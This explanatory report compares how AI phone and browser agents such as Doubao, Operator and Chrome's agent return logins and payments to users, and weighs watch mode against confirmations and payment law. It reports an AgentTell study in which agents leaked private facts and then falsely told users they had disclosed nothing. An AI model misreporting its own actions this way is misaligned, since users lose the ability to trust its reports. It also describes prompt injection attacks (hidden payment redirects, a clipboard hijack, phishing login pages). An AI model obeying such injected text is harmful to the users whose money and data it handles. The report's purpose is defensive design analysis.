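A phone agent moves between apps, and each app's owner may have its own view of whether agents should operate there. In September 2026, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant, which operates other apps by reading the screen and simulating taps. 爱范儿's *新「豆包手机」首发体验，智能手机正在变成「行动终端」* (2026), a review on a Chinese technology site, found that Doubao asked the user to take over and confirm when a task involved payments, private matters or irreversible steps.

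吕 (2026), in *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行*, tested Nubia's Doubao AI phone by asking for a hot latte. Doubao could not use the shopping apps Taobao and JD, so it suggested ByteDance's Douyin. After the reporter approved, it chose a coffee shop there and handed control back for the payment. It refused to book travel tickets because that would involve identity documents and a payment password, but the reporter could copy the details it had found into a ticketing app.

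Taxis were an exception. Once the user had turned on password-free payment for the ride-hailing company Caocao, Doubao could choose and order a car from a single request. Because the user had approved the payments in advance, they apparently didn't have to return to pay the fare.

Doubao doesn't require users to watch, and it can work in the background while they use the phone for something else. The 爱范儿 reviewer had it find event invitations in a photo album, add them to a calendar and plan the journeys. This took 17 minutes and needed almost no attention.

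ByteDance also lets the owners of other apps decide what Doubao may do in them. An earlier prototype operated WeChat and shopping apps by tapping through them, and 吕 reports that users were soon forced out of their WeChat accounts. Days after the prototype's release, Doubao's team announced tighter limits on financial apps, according to TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025). With the consumer version, ByteDance introduced a protocol that lets developers refuse all automation in their apps or only certain actions. 董 (2026), in *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择*, lists screenshots, simulated input and changes to content among the actions they can restrict.

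By mid-October 151 apps had refused Doubao access, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). They included WeChat, the payment service Alipay and apps from two large banks. Doubao stays out of these apps even if the user is willing to watch it work. It plans to gradually start operating the apps that never replied, according to their level of risk.

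Open phone agents leave more to the model. *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, a guide from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists ten actions its model can choose, mostly basic ones like tapping, typing and swiping. One, "Take_over", asks the user to step in for a login or a CAPTCHA. The model decides when to select it, so a model that misreads a login page might carry on without the user. The project's page, *AutoGLM* (2024), also describes a built-in confirmation for sensitive actions. The page offers the full code and model for download, so a technically skilled user could probably remove both safeguards.

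### The rules side by side

| Product | What triggers the rule | Must the user stay? | Who enters the password | Who completes the payment | Can the user switch it off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome auto browse | A fixed list for banking and medical sites; partly a model's judgment for actions | No, though Google advises monitoring | Password Manager with permission, or the user | Chrome may ask the user to take over | Only by turning off the agent |
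| Gemini Spark in a remote browser | A step that needs the user, such as a login | No; it works with the user's device off | The user | No separate rule stated | The user can cancel the task |
| Claude in Chrome | The chosen mode, the type of site and the type of action | No by default; manual mode can ask at every action | Claude needs permission to enter sensitive data | The user, without Claude | Most approvals, but not the ban on payments |
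| Browse with Copilot | Site lists and sensitive sites or actions | Copilot asks for monitoring or takeover on banking and email | The user, unless already signed in | The user enters the details; Copilot asks for supervision | Site approvals only, as far as Microsoft states |
| Doubao phone assistant | The app owner's choice and the type of step | No | The user handles identity checks and payment passwords | The user, except where password-free payment is on | Password-free payment removes one handover |
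| AutoGLM-Phone | The model's choice | No | The user | Confirmation for sensitive actions | Possibly, by changing the code |

None of these six agents enforces the user's continuous presence, as Operator's watch mode did. Only Copilot's rules call for the user to monitor the agent on particular sites, and the user can take control instead. The other five need the user only at set moments, unless a Claude user chooses to approve every action.

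The makers agree most about payments and much less about passwords. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and ByteDance normally leave some part of a payment to the user, although advance approval can remove that step, as it does with Caocao's taxis. Google's agent can get help from a password manager that Microsoft's agent may not use, but both agents can use an account the user is already signed in to.

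These differences would show when a user has an agent pay the second month's electricity bill. In Chrome, a user who had allowed automatic sign-in might start the task and get no prompt until the payment. Copilot would probably ask the user to supervise as soon as it reached the mailbox.

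## The argument for making users watch

OpenAI's argument for watch mode, spread across several documents from 2025, is that mistakes on sites such as email and banking do more harm than mistakes elsewhere, and that a user who watches the agent on those sites can catch them. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second depends on what the user notices and how quickly they react. Under plausible guesses about both, watching is an inefficient way to prevent harm.

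### Severity and reversibility

OpenAI graded actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it, and the two ratings can differ. It gives a typo in a sent email as an example of a very minor mistake and a large transfer to the wrong party as a severe one. The user may be unable to take back either, so reversibility alone would put them in the same class. Deleting a whole calendar does little lasting damage if the user can restore it from the trash. The mistakes that most need a safeguard are both very harmful and hard to undo. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind Operator, gives the example of permanently deleting an important document.

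This grading helps explain why OpenAI used several safeguards instead of one. A purchase happens at a recognisable moment, so the agent can stop there and ask. A bank transfer also does, but the possible loss is so large that OpenAI had Operator refuse to make one. In a mailbox, it is harder to predict which click will do damage. The agent might copy a private detail into a reply, or select 300 emails instead of three. That may be why OpenAI applied watch mode to the whole site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also argues for matching oversight to risk. Designers need not treat transfers, deletions, passwords and outgoing messages the same way, but they should explicitly choose how to handle each.

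The site is a crude measure of risk, though. A rule based on email and banking sites would make the user watch the agent read the amount on an emailed electricity bill, which is harmless, but might let them leave while it orders medicine from an online pharmacy, where the wrong dose could be dangerous.

### Three sources of harm

OpenAI also sorted harms by source. The user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a mistake, or the website may be hostile. On the electricity errand, a user might try to get into a neighbour's account, the agent might pay last month's bill again, or an email might contain a hidden instruction to send money elsewhere.

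OpenAI's document for ChatGPT agent listed watch mode as a protection against all three risks. It works best against the model's own mistakes, because the user knows, for example, which bill they meant to pay. It offers less protection against harmful requests, because the user who made the request is also the one supervising. Watch mode could at most slow down someone who wanted to send spam from many accounts, by making them watch each run.

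Watching helps against a hostile website only if the user can see some sign of the attack. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes how an Atlas user showed that a web page could hide a "copy to clipboard" command in a button. When the agent clicked the button, the page replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link. Anyone watching would have seen an ordinary click. The harm would come later, if the user pasted the link, landed on a fake site and typed in a password and security code.

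### What watching can cover that a confirmation cannot

A confirmation prompt works only when the agent can pause before a final step, such as clicking "Pay" or "Send". OpenAI described the purpose of confirmations as letting the user check the model's work "before it becomes permanent". Some harm happens without such a step, because the agent gives information away a little at a time.

*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Amazon and eBay. Agents received shopping requests along with personal material, such as emails and chat histories, that was only partly relevant to the purchase. In one example, the user needs glucose test strips, and the material also reveals that the user is divorced and lives on $1,000 a month. An agent might type "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into the search box, or search for plain test strips and then click on a filter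 for divorce-party supplies. The shop can learn about the divorce either way. Over 1,080 runs, agents disclosed irrelevant facts five times as often through clicks, scrolling and other navigation as through typed text.

A search or a click on a filter doesn't commit the user to anything, so an agent following the usual confirmation rules would have no reason to ask for approval first. A user who is watching could see the search and stop the agent. Even a late intervention can help. If the agent reveals the user's divorce in its first search and their income in its fourth, a user who steps in after the second search keeps their income private. Stepping in just after the agent clicks to make a payment doesn't help unless the seller or the bank can reverse it.

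Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, tested a leak that is harder to see. Their agents learned a private fact about the user on one website, then did a task on another. They were told not to tell any website the user's personal details. In one scenario, the agent read that the user belonged to a trade union, then registered them for a community event. The event's site offered registration through the union or without any organization, and both routes worked equally well. Agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the union route in 90.3% of sessions. Across all 20 scenarios, agents revealed the private fact in 61.1% of sessions.

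In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user in its final message that it had disclosed nothing. This is a good argument for watching the agent instead of reading its report afterwards. But nobody watched the agents in either study, so neither shows that a person would have caught the leaks. To catch the one in the union scenario, a watcher would have to realise that an ordinary registration button reveals a membership.

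There may also be easier remedies. When Roh and colleagues removed the irrelevant facts before the run, the agents had less to leak and completed up to 17.9% more of their tasks. Instructions in the prompt worked less well and sometimes made the oversharing worse. Removing facts in advance is practical for a shopping request but much harder for a mailbox, where the agent has to search through everything to find one bill.

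In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the general case for supervising an agent while it works. Developers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so they cannot test them all before release. Reviewing only the finished result misses errors. Someone therefore has to judge the steps as they happen, although Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users can do this with current tools.

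### How much harm a watching user prevents

A user prevents harm by watching only if they are paying attention when the error happens, recognise it as an error, and stop the agent before the damage is done. As a formula:

**share of harm prevented = chance the user is attending × chance they recognise the error × chance they stop it in time**

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the middle one is the chance that a user who is already paying attention recognises the error. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. The values in this table are illustrative, not measured.

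| Case | Attending | Recognising | Stopping in time | Harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 21% |
| Watching with perfect attention | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Confirmation | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 42% |

With these values, 79% of the harm still happens even though the user stays for the whole task. A confirmation prevents twice as much harm as watching, because the agent waits for the user's answer before acting, so the user can't respond too late. Even a user who never looked away would prevent less harm by watching than a fairly distracted user who had to approve the action.

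Confirmation's advantage over watching assumes that the agent always asks and that all the harm passes through a step the agent can hold back. If the agent asked in nine cases out of ten, the share of harm prevented would fall from 42% to 38%. If half the harm came from gradual disclosure, which has no such step, confirmation would prevent 42% of the other half, or 21% of the total, the same as watching. On these numbers, watching is the better single safeguard only where most of the harm has no step the agent can hold back.

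The chance of catching a problem would also differ between the two safeguards. A confirmation needs a few seconds of attention, while watching needs many minutes, and attention tends to fade. But someone who has watched the agent knows which email the bill came from, and might recognise a forgery that looks fine on a payment screen. Watching does seem to offer some protection. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised the agent.

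### The price of the user's time

Suppose 5 tasks in 100 go seriously wrong, which is close to what OpenAI found before it added safeguards to Operator. Suppose also that each task takes ten minutes to watch and the user values their time at $20 an hour. Watching one task then costs $3.33.

Over 100 tasks, the user spends $333 worth of time. Five of the tasks would go wrong, and watching prevents 21% of the harm, which is equivalent to saving about one of the five. Watching therefore pays only if the average serious error would cost more than about $317:

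**break-even loss = $3.33 ÷ (0.05 × 0.21) ≈ $317**

Most shopping errors cost much less than that. If the agent pays an electricity bill twice, the supplier will probably refund the money or credit it to the next bill. A payment to a fraudster or a leaked bank statement could cost far more. The arithmetic supports OpenAI's decision to limit watch mode to sensitive sites, since the same ten minutes of watching are more likely to be worthwhile on a bank's site than on a shoe shop's.

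A confirmation is much cheaper. If it takes the user 30 seconds, it costs about 17 cents. With the illustrative share of 42%, it saves more than it costs once the average loss exceeds about $8.

Watching can be worth more to users than the average loss it prevents. People buy insurance even though it costs more than they expect to get back, and someone might similarly spend ten minutes watching an agent to avoid even a small chance of losing their savings. Some harms also have no obvious price, such as having private medical information sent to an employer.

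A company has at least two reasons to require watching instead of leaving the choice to the user. The company knows how often its agent fails, and the user usually doesn't. The harm can also fall on someone else. If the agent forwards a friend's email about an illness, the friend suffers, and the user may not consider that when deciding whether to watch.

An estimate of the requirement's benefit should also count only the people whose behaviour it changes. If users would be attentive 20% of the time without the rule, raising that to 60% prevents an extra 14% of the harm, not 21%.

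### Delegation, attention and false security

People use an agent mainly to avoid doing a task themselves, and watching it uses up much of the time they save. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, objects even to having users approve each purchase once, which in her view makes the agent "a faster checkout button". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds that a person might closely supervise one agent but not hundreds. A user with many agents has to choose which ones to watch.

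The usual reply is that watch mode applies only in sensitive places, so the user is free the rest of the time. This reply is weak for a personal assistant, because so many of its errands start in email, which is one of those sensitive places. But people also delegate for reasons other than saving time. Someone with arthritis may be glad to have an agent do the typing even if they have to sit beside it.

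Anthropic says that repeated approval prompts cause friction and that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, the user can instead review and edit the whole plan before the work begins. This takes less time than watching the agent, but a user reviewing the plan cannot anticipate a hidden instruction in an email that the agent has not opened yet.

A second difficulty is that watch mode checks whether the user is present, while the formula depends on whether the user is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues note that having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable. Pausing the agent when the user leaves does raise the chance of attention above zero, since a user in another room cannot see an error and one half-reading the news in front of the screen might. But nothing in the mechanism brings that chance close to 1. Willison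 compared watch mode to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel. He found it reasonable in theory but wanted to see it work before counting it as a real protection.

He also worried that hearing about Atlas's many overlapping defences, of which watch mode is one, could give users a false sense of security. Attackers can keep trying until something gets through, so he considers 99% a failing grade in security.

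Watch mode could encourage people to give the agent access to accounts they would otherwise keep to themselves. With the illustrative figures, the rule prevents 21% of the harm, but that benefit would disappear if the rule also led users to give the agent about 27% more risky work. The danger is greater when the rule fails silently, as it may have done in Willison's test at an online bank, because the user is relying on a pause that doesn't happen.

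Willison's standard suits attacks better than accidents. Attackers look for gaps in an agent's safeguards, but mistakes such as misreading a date aren't aimed at those gaps, so a rule that catches a fifth of such mistakes reduces them by a fifth. That can make the rule worth having, but it can still be a poor reason to trust the agent with an inbox that contains malicious emails.

### Who is responsible when the user was supposed to watch

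In the help page for its Chrome agent, Google tells users they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. It also calls monitoring the most important protection and says Chrome's safeguards are not meant to replace it. A company that gives this advice can say the user should have been watching when something goes wrong.

Anthropic also says that users remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, including the messages it sends and the data it opens or changes. The newer side panel approves actions automatically by default, so users who keep that setting are responsible for many steps they never approved and may never have seen.

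Critics object that this gives the job of oversight to the people least able to do it. On the day Atlas launched, Willison wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that its main defence against prompt injection seemed to be the user watching carefully at all times. OpenAI described its other defences the next day. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, the organizations that deploy agents and users should share the work of oversight. They say it now falls almost entirely on users, who have hardly any tools for it. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that most people who download AI browsers don't understand what they are sharing, so they are "not really opting in knowingly".

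There is a case for leaving some responsibility with the user, who chose the task and knows things the company doesn't, such as that their electricity bill is normally £90. If companies paid for every mistake, users would have little reason to read what they approve. But these reasons don't justify holding users responsible for a hidden instruction that no person could have seen.

Wagman suggests settling in advance who should pay for an agent's bad judgment, for example by asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. She imagines asking an agent to plan a family vacation for $5,000, and it books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorized the payments and the sellers delivered what the agent ordered, so nobody has obviously broken a rule. Existing card dispute processes may help, but they do not clearly settle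 who should bear the loss.

On that test, the user would be responsible for whatever a good confirmation shows them, because reading a name and an amount takes a few seconds. The company would be responsible for most of what happens between confirmations, when the user's only protection is to watch for ten minutes, which may well fail. Wagman cites a precedent from the card industry, where certain losses from counterfeit cards fell on whichever party had not adopted chip technology. That gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents would give their makers a reason to improve automatic checks instead of telling users to watch more closely.

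### Watch mode as one temporary layer

OpenAI never relied on watch mode alone. It described safeguards that "stack", each removing some of the remaining risk, and in the system card it called watch mode, confirmations and refusals "speed bumps" for attackers. Parker similarly defends Chrome's layers as a way to make attacks difficult and costly. On this view, missing 79% of the harm is not a serious objection to watching, provided that other safeguards catch most of it and watching catches some of what they miss.

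A person watching adds a useful layer of protection because people and models tend to fail in different ways. The user might notice an unfamiliar company name that the model overlooks. But both can also fail at once. The user cannot see a hidden instruction, and if it leads the agent to conclude that no confirmation is needed, the user gets no warning.

The same reasoning explains why a company might want watch mode only temporarily. Suppose that better models and automatic checks stop nine out of ten serious errors, so that 5 in 1,000 tasks go wrong instead of 5 in 100. Watching still takes ten minutes but prevents much less harm, so the break-even loss rises from about $317 to about $3,170. A strict rule suits a new agent with a high or unknown error rate, and the company can relax it as the evidence improves. OpenAI presented watch mode as provisional. In the post that Willison annotated,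 OpenAI's Dane Stuckey described the long-term goal as an agent that users could trust like a competent, security-aware colleague.

The confirmations in OpenAI's cloud browser can replace watching when the agent makes a payment or a booking, because it can pause before that specific step. They do much less to prevent gradual disclosure. An agent can type too much about its user into a search box without reaching a payment or login page, so only an automatic check could stop it.

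## Why logins and payments are handed back to the user

Watching an agent prevents harm only if the user is attentive. Most of the protection from a takeover doesn't depend on attention, because the user supplies something the agent should not have, such as a password, or cannot give, such as consent to spend money. The password stays hidden from the model even if the user is distracted while typing it. The exception is the final check of a payment, when the user has to concentrate for a few seconds to notice a wrong amount or an unfamiliar recipient.

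### Passwords and codes

A model that works from screenshots receives whatever is on the screen. Websites usually hide passwords behind dots, but they often show security codes and card numbers in plain text, so a screenshot could capture them. If the agent typed the password itself, the model might also need the password in its text input. An attacker could then use a prompt injection to tell the model to enter that password on the attacker's site. Since many people reuse passwords, this could expose their other accounts too.

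The other reason for a takeover is that the website may need evidence that the account holder is present. A bank asks for a password and a code from the customer's phone for this purpose. If an agent could supply both, the bank would learn only that the customer had once given the agent access. An agent can gain this ability by accident, because some sites send their codes by email, and an agent already working in the user's mailbox could read the code and enter it without handing control to the user.

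### A login page that the agent chose

People who log in to their bank on their own usually open its app, use a bookmark or type the address. In a takeover, they log in on a page that the agent found, perhaps through a link in an email. On the electricity errand, a forged bill could link to a copy of the supplier's website. The agent follows the link, reaches a login form and hands control to the user, who expected to be asked for a password at about that point. The fake page is more convincing because the request does come from the agent. A security code may not help, because the attacker can use the fake page to pass the password and code immediately to the real site and keep the resulting session.

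OpenAI's cloud browser addresses this problem with a phishing check and a preview of the page. Repetition doesn't make the checking model less careful, but an attacker may have designed the page to fool it, and OpenAI gives no figure on its help page for how often it misses a fake. The preview relies on the user to spot one wrong letter in a web address, possibly on a phone. A user who has any doubt can give the agent the supplier's web address from an old paper bill and have it start again from there.

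### The session that remains

Hiding the password from the agent does not limit what it can do once the user has signed in. Notebookcheck points out that the session cookie left in OpenAI's cloud browser also bypasses two-factor authentication. That cookie is stored on a computer the user cannot see.

Suppose a user signs in to their electricity supplier in October to compare plans. In December they ask the agent to find a plumber, and one of the pages it reads contains a hidden instruction to open the supplier's account and change the contact address. If the user is still signed in, no login page appears, so neither the takeover nor the phishing check happens. The user has probably already approved the supplier's site, so the only remaining protection is a confirmation, which appears only if the agent classifies the change as consequential.

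The user can end the session by clearing that site's data in ChatGPT's settings. They then have to log in again next time, which seems worthwhile for a mailbox or a bank. Websites can also limit the damage by asking signed-in users to prove their identity again before a sensitive step. European law requires payment providers to do this.

### The last check before a payment

Article 97 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366*, which governs payment services, requires payment providers to apply "strong customer authentication" when a customer accesses a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of payment fraud. The customer must give at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. There are exemptions, such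 as for some small payments.

For remote payments, the authentication must also link the transaction to a specific amount and payee. Suppose an agent prepares a €90 payment to the electricity supplier. The bank's app shows the customer the amount and the supplier's name, and the customer approves with a fingerprint. If a hidden instruction then leads the agent to change the amount or the payee, the approval no longer matches and the payment should fail.

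Approving a payment in the bank's app is a stronger safeguard than confirming it in the agent's chat. In the chat, the agent describes its own action, so a model that has misread the bill will describe the payment wrongly. The bank's app shows the payment details the bank has received. But it cannot protect a customer who approves a forged bill without reading the payee's name.

The user's approval also serves as evidence if a purchase is disputed. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), each approval in ChatGPT Wallet creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. This record supports the user if the agent orders two kettles after the user approved one, but it supports the seller if the user didn't notice that the approval screen showed two. The payment step that companies present as protection for the user therefore also protects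 the companies.

### Who bears the loss under existing law

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments, and limits a consumer's loss from unauthorized transfers. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute software to merchants, gives the limits as $50 if the consumer reports the problem within two business days and up to $500 after that. If the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank statement, there is no limit on later losses.

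A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access to the person who made it. This exclusion matters a great deal for agents. If a woman lends her son her debit card for groceries and he buys a games console, she is fully liable for that purchase and any others he makes until she tells the bank that he may no longer make transfers.

US rules treat a consumer who is tricked into revealing a password differently from one who lends someone a card. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer who reveals a password to a fraudster has not "furnished" it, and carelessness cannot raise their liability above the normal limits. A US user who types a banking password into a fake page during a takeover should therefore recover most of what the thief takes if they report it quickly.

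European law protects careless users less. Article 74 of the directive, in the text reproduced by Better Regulation, normally limits the payer's share of an unauthorized payment to €50 when someone has stolen or misused their card or login. The limit does not apply if the payer was grossly negligent in keeping the login details safe, and a bank might argue that ignoring an obviously wrong web address was grossly negligent. But if the payment provider did not require strong authentication, the payer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

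### Where AI agents fit

None of these rules mentions AI agents, and lawyers disagree about how much that matters. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". It argues that people who give their login or card details to someone else, including an AI agent, have to accept the consequences unless they have told the bank that the permission is over or the bank broke its own security procedures. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) argues that agents could greatly increase what banks owe under the same regulation. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, says it is uncertain how existing rules apply to agent payments. Chargeflow looked for CFPB guidance on AI agents in November 2026 and found none.

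Goodwin's reading is persuasive when the user knowingly let the agent pay. The agent is software, but Regulation E's definition of a person includes organizations, so the company that runs the agent could count as the person given access, and the user would bear the loss. The user would also bear the loss if a court treated the agent as the user's own tool, because the user would then have made the transfer.

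Two other cases are harder. In the first, a user signs an agent in to their bank only to look up a balance, and it makes a transfer. The exclusion applies to anyone who received the means of access, but the official comment describes someone who also had authority to make transfers. The user might also argue that they never gave the agent the password, because they typed it into a form the model could not read. The bank could reply that the password still went to a browser on the agent company's computer.

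In the second case, a prompt injection leads the agent to pay an attacker. The attacker deceived the agent, not the user, and never obtained the password. The CFPB's closest example is probably a fraudster who hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet to make a payment, which the CFPB treats as unauthorized. A bank could object that here the user chose the agent and gave it the access it used to make the payment.

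Credit cards fall under a different rule, Regulation Z. It treats a payment as authorized if the person making it had actual, implied or "apparent" authority, meaning they reasonably seemed to have permission. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Credit card holders can also dispute goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin says the merchant usually bears the loss in such disputes, so a credit card may be the safer way to let an agent shop.

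According to Chargeflow, the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes cardholders responsible for any actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider", a company whose agent pays on their behalf. But the CFPB says that private network rules cannot reduce a bank's duties under Regulation E. If a regulator or court decides that an agent's debit card payment was unauthorized, Visa's rule would not remove the consumer's legal protection.

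A user can also have a dispute with the agent's maker, which Goodwin considers the more serious gap. The outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that they never authorized an unusable ticket.

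European and British law have similar gaps. The think tank CERRE finds that existing EU rules do little to settle how the consumer, the agent's maker and the seller should share such a loss. In Britain, a payment is authorized if the payer consented in the way they had agreed with the provider, and someone else may start it for them. It is still unclear whether that consent covers a particular purchase. The Treasury asked in July 2026 whether the rules should change, and by mid-November it had not published its response.

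A US user who stops trusting an agent with their bank account should tell the bank as well as clear the session. Clearing the session stops the agent from using it, but under Regulation E, the user's liability for transfers by someone they had given access ends only when they notify the bank.

### Signing in with a password manager

According to Parker, Google's agent in Chrome can let a password manager sign in, which keeps the stored passwords out of the model's direct reach. This can be quicker and safer than a user takeover. Password managers normally match a saved login to the exact web address, so they don't offer it on a lookalike page, where a tired person might type the password. The protection fails if the user sees the empty form, assumes the password manager is broken, and copies the password in by hand.

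A password manager can't handle every login on its own, because the user still has to create the first password and a site may ask for a code from a separate device. When it does work, the agent gets the same signed-in session as it would after a takeover. The user taps "approve" instead of typing a password, and people who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

### Paying without typing a card number

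ChatGPT Wallet similarly requires the user only to review the payment and approve it with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. A prompt injection therefore cannot extract the real number from the agent, and a later data breach at the shop cannot expose it.

The user still has to be reachable for every purchase. According to Constantin, OpenAI expects users to eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and let the agent make purchases within those limits. Visa expects the same change to come gradually. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa's agents will at first mostly send the user a notification to approve. In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Visa's Jack Forestell imagines an agent that offers to stop checking with the user after a thousand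 approved purchases.

Simply removing the check would leave nothing between a misled model and the user's money. Payment companies are therefore developing a limited authority that the user signs in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Google has donated to an industry standards group, uses signed "mandates" to record what the user authorized, and a newer version supports purchases when the user is not present. In outline, such a system can work like this:

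1. The user sets the limits, such as the shop, the highest price and an expiry date.
2. The user's device adds a digital signature. If anyone alters the limits afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
3. The agent finds the item and submits the order along with the signed limits.
4. A payment program, separate from the model, compares the two. It pays if the order is within the limits and refuses if it is not.

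The fourth step makes this safer than telling an agent in the chat to spend no more than $130. A model might misread that instruction, or hidden text on the web page might override it. That step uses an ordinary program that compares two numbers and doesn't read the web page.

Visa's October rules contain several of the same elements. Chargeflow reports that an agent's provider must verify the cardholder's identity and consent before it stores a card, and that payment instructions must have an expiry date. The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has set.

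### One pair of boots, bought two ways

Suppose a user in the United States wants a particular model of walking boots in size 9. The shop charges $118 for the boots and $9 for delivery, a total of $127. The second column assumes a payment system that enforces every limit the user signs.

| Stage | Takeover at the payment page | Authority signed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agent starts | The user types the request | The user types the request, then sees and signs the limits: one order, this shop, at most $130 including delivery, by Friday at 8 p.m. |
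| While the agent shops | The user can do something else but has to be reachable | The user can be asleep |
| At payment | The user sees the shop's own page with the boots, the size and the $127 total, types the card number and presses "Buy" | The user sees nothing; the payment program checks the shop, the total, the date and whether the authority has already been used |
| Afterwards | The user already knows what they bought | The user sees a receipt for $127 |

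If delivery costs $15 instead of $9, the total is $133, which is $3 over the limit. A user at the payment page could accept the difference, but the payment program rejects the charge and the agent has to ask the user. A limit set too close to the expected price will therefore bring back many of the interruptions it was meant to remove, while a generous one gives the agent more room to overspend.

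If a hidden instruction sends the agent to a fake shop, the signed authority protects the user better than handing the payment back does. The shop doesn't match the authority, so no money moves, whereas a user who trusts the agent might type their card number into the fake shop's form. Even if the agent misspends the full amount it is authorized to spend, the user loses at most $130. A thief with the card number could try to spend up to the card's limit.

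Takeover is better when the agent has made a poor choice at the right shop. A user who looks at the page may notice that the basket contains size 8 instead of size 9, or that the sale is final. The payment program would approve either purchase because the shop, price and date are within the limits. The user could add "size 9" and "refundable" to the authority, but this helps only if the user thinks of those details beforehand and the shop sends them in a form the program can check. Goodwin recommends a further pause for unusual merchants or amounts, which would catch some bad purchases but not the wrong size.

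A signed limit such as "at most €130, from any of these three shops" is also hard to reconcile with the European rule on authentication, which requires a specific amount and payee. The bank may still have to ask the customer to authenticate at the moment of payment unless an exemption applies.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November and not yet law, would cover the purchase contract rather than the bank payment. According to Chargeflow's account of Article 26, makers of shopping agents would have to let consumers choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet criteria such as a price threshold, or none. Users who chose none would still have to confirm any purchase that the agent's maker was paid to propose.

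## What developers measured in their own tests

The number of confirmations a user can safely give up depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how reliably it asks before acting. OpenAI published figures on both when it launched Operator in January 2025. It has since replaced the model Operator used at launch, so the figures are now mainly a baseline for judging later agents.

### Operator's errors and confirmations

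OpenAI tested how often Operator made mistakes by giving a version without safeguards 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. This version made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: it sent an email to the wrong person, twice wrongly removed labels from many emails at once, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food.

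The test covered only 100 tasks, so the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Three of the five errors involved email, which supports OpenAI's choice of email as its main example for watch mode. But the error with the medication reminder could have caused the most harm, and watch mode might not have covered it.

OpenAI says it cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, primarily through confirmations. It tested these on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. On a separate set of artificially generated requests, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it should have refused, such as banking transactions.

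Recall doesn't measure unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be too tedious to use. OpenAI gives no figure for how often Operator asked when it didn't need to.

The 90% reduction in risk is suspiciously close to the 92% recall. If confirmations accounted for the whole reduction, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were asked about (0.90 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.98). With the illustrative values used earlier for a user's attention and recognition, 0.6 and 0.7, the reduction would be only 39% (0.92 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.39). OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at 90%, but it may have counted an error as prevented whenever the agent asked first.

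### A task with three confirmations

One errand can include several actions that need approval. Suppose an agent has to email a plumber, book a visit and pay a deposit, and that it has a 92% chance of asking before each. If the misses are independent, so that missing one confirmation makes missing another no more likely, then:

**chance of at least one missed confirmation = 1 − 0.92³ ≈ 22%**

Real misses are probably not independent. An agent that doesn't recognise one booking as consequential may not recognise the next one either, which would concentrate the misses in fewer tasks. In the extreme case, where the agent misses either all three confirmations or none, only 8% of tasks would have a miss. A missed confirmation also does no harm if the action was correct.

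### The next two models

In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on o3. When OpenAI (2025) reran the confirmation test, recall rose to 94%, and Operator asked before every financial transaction in the set.

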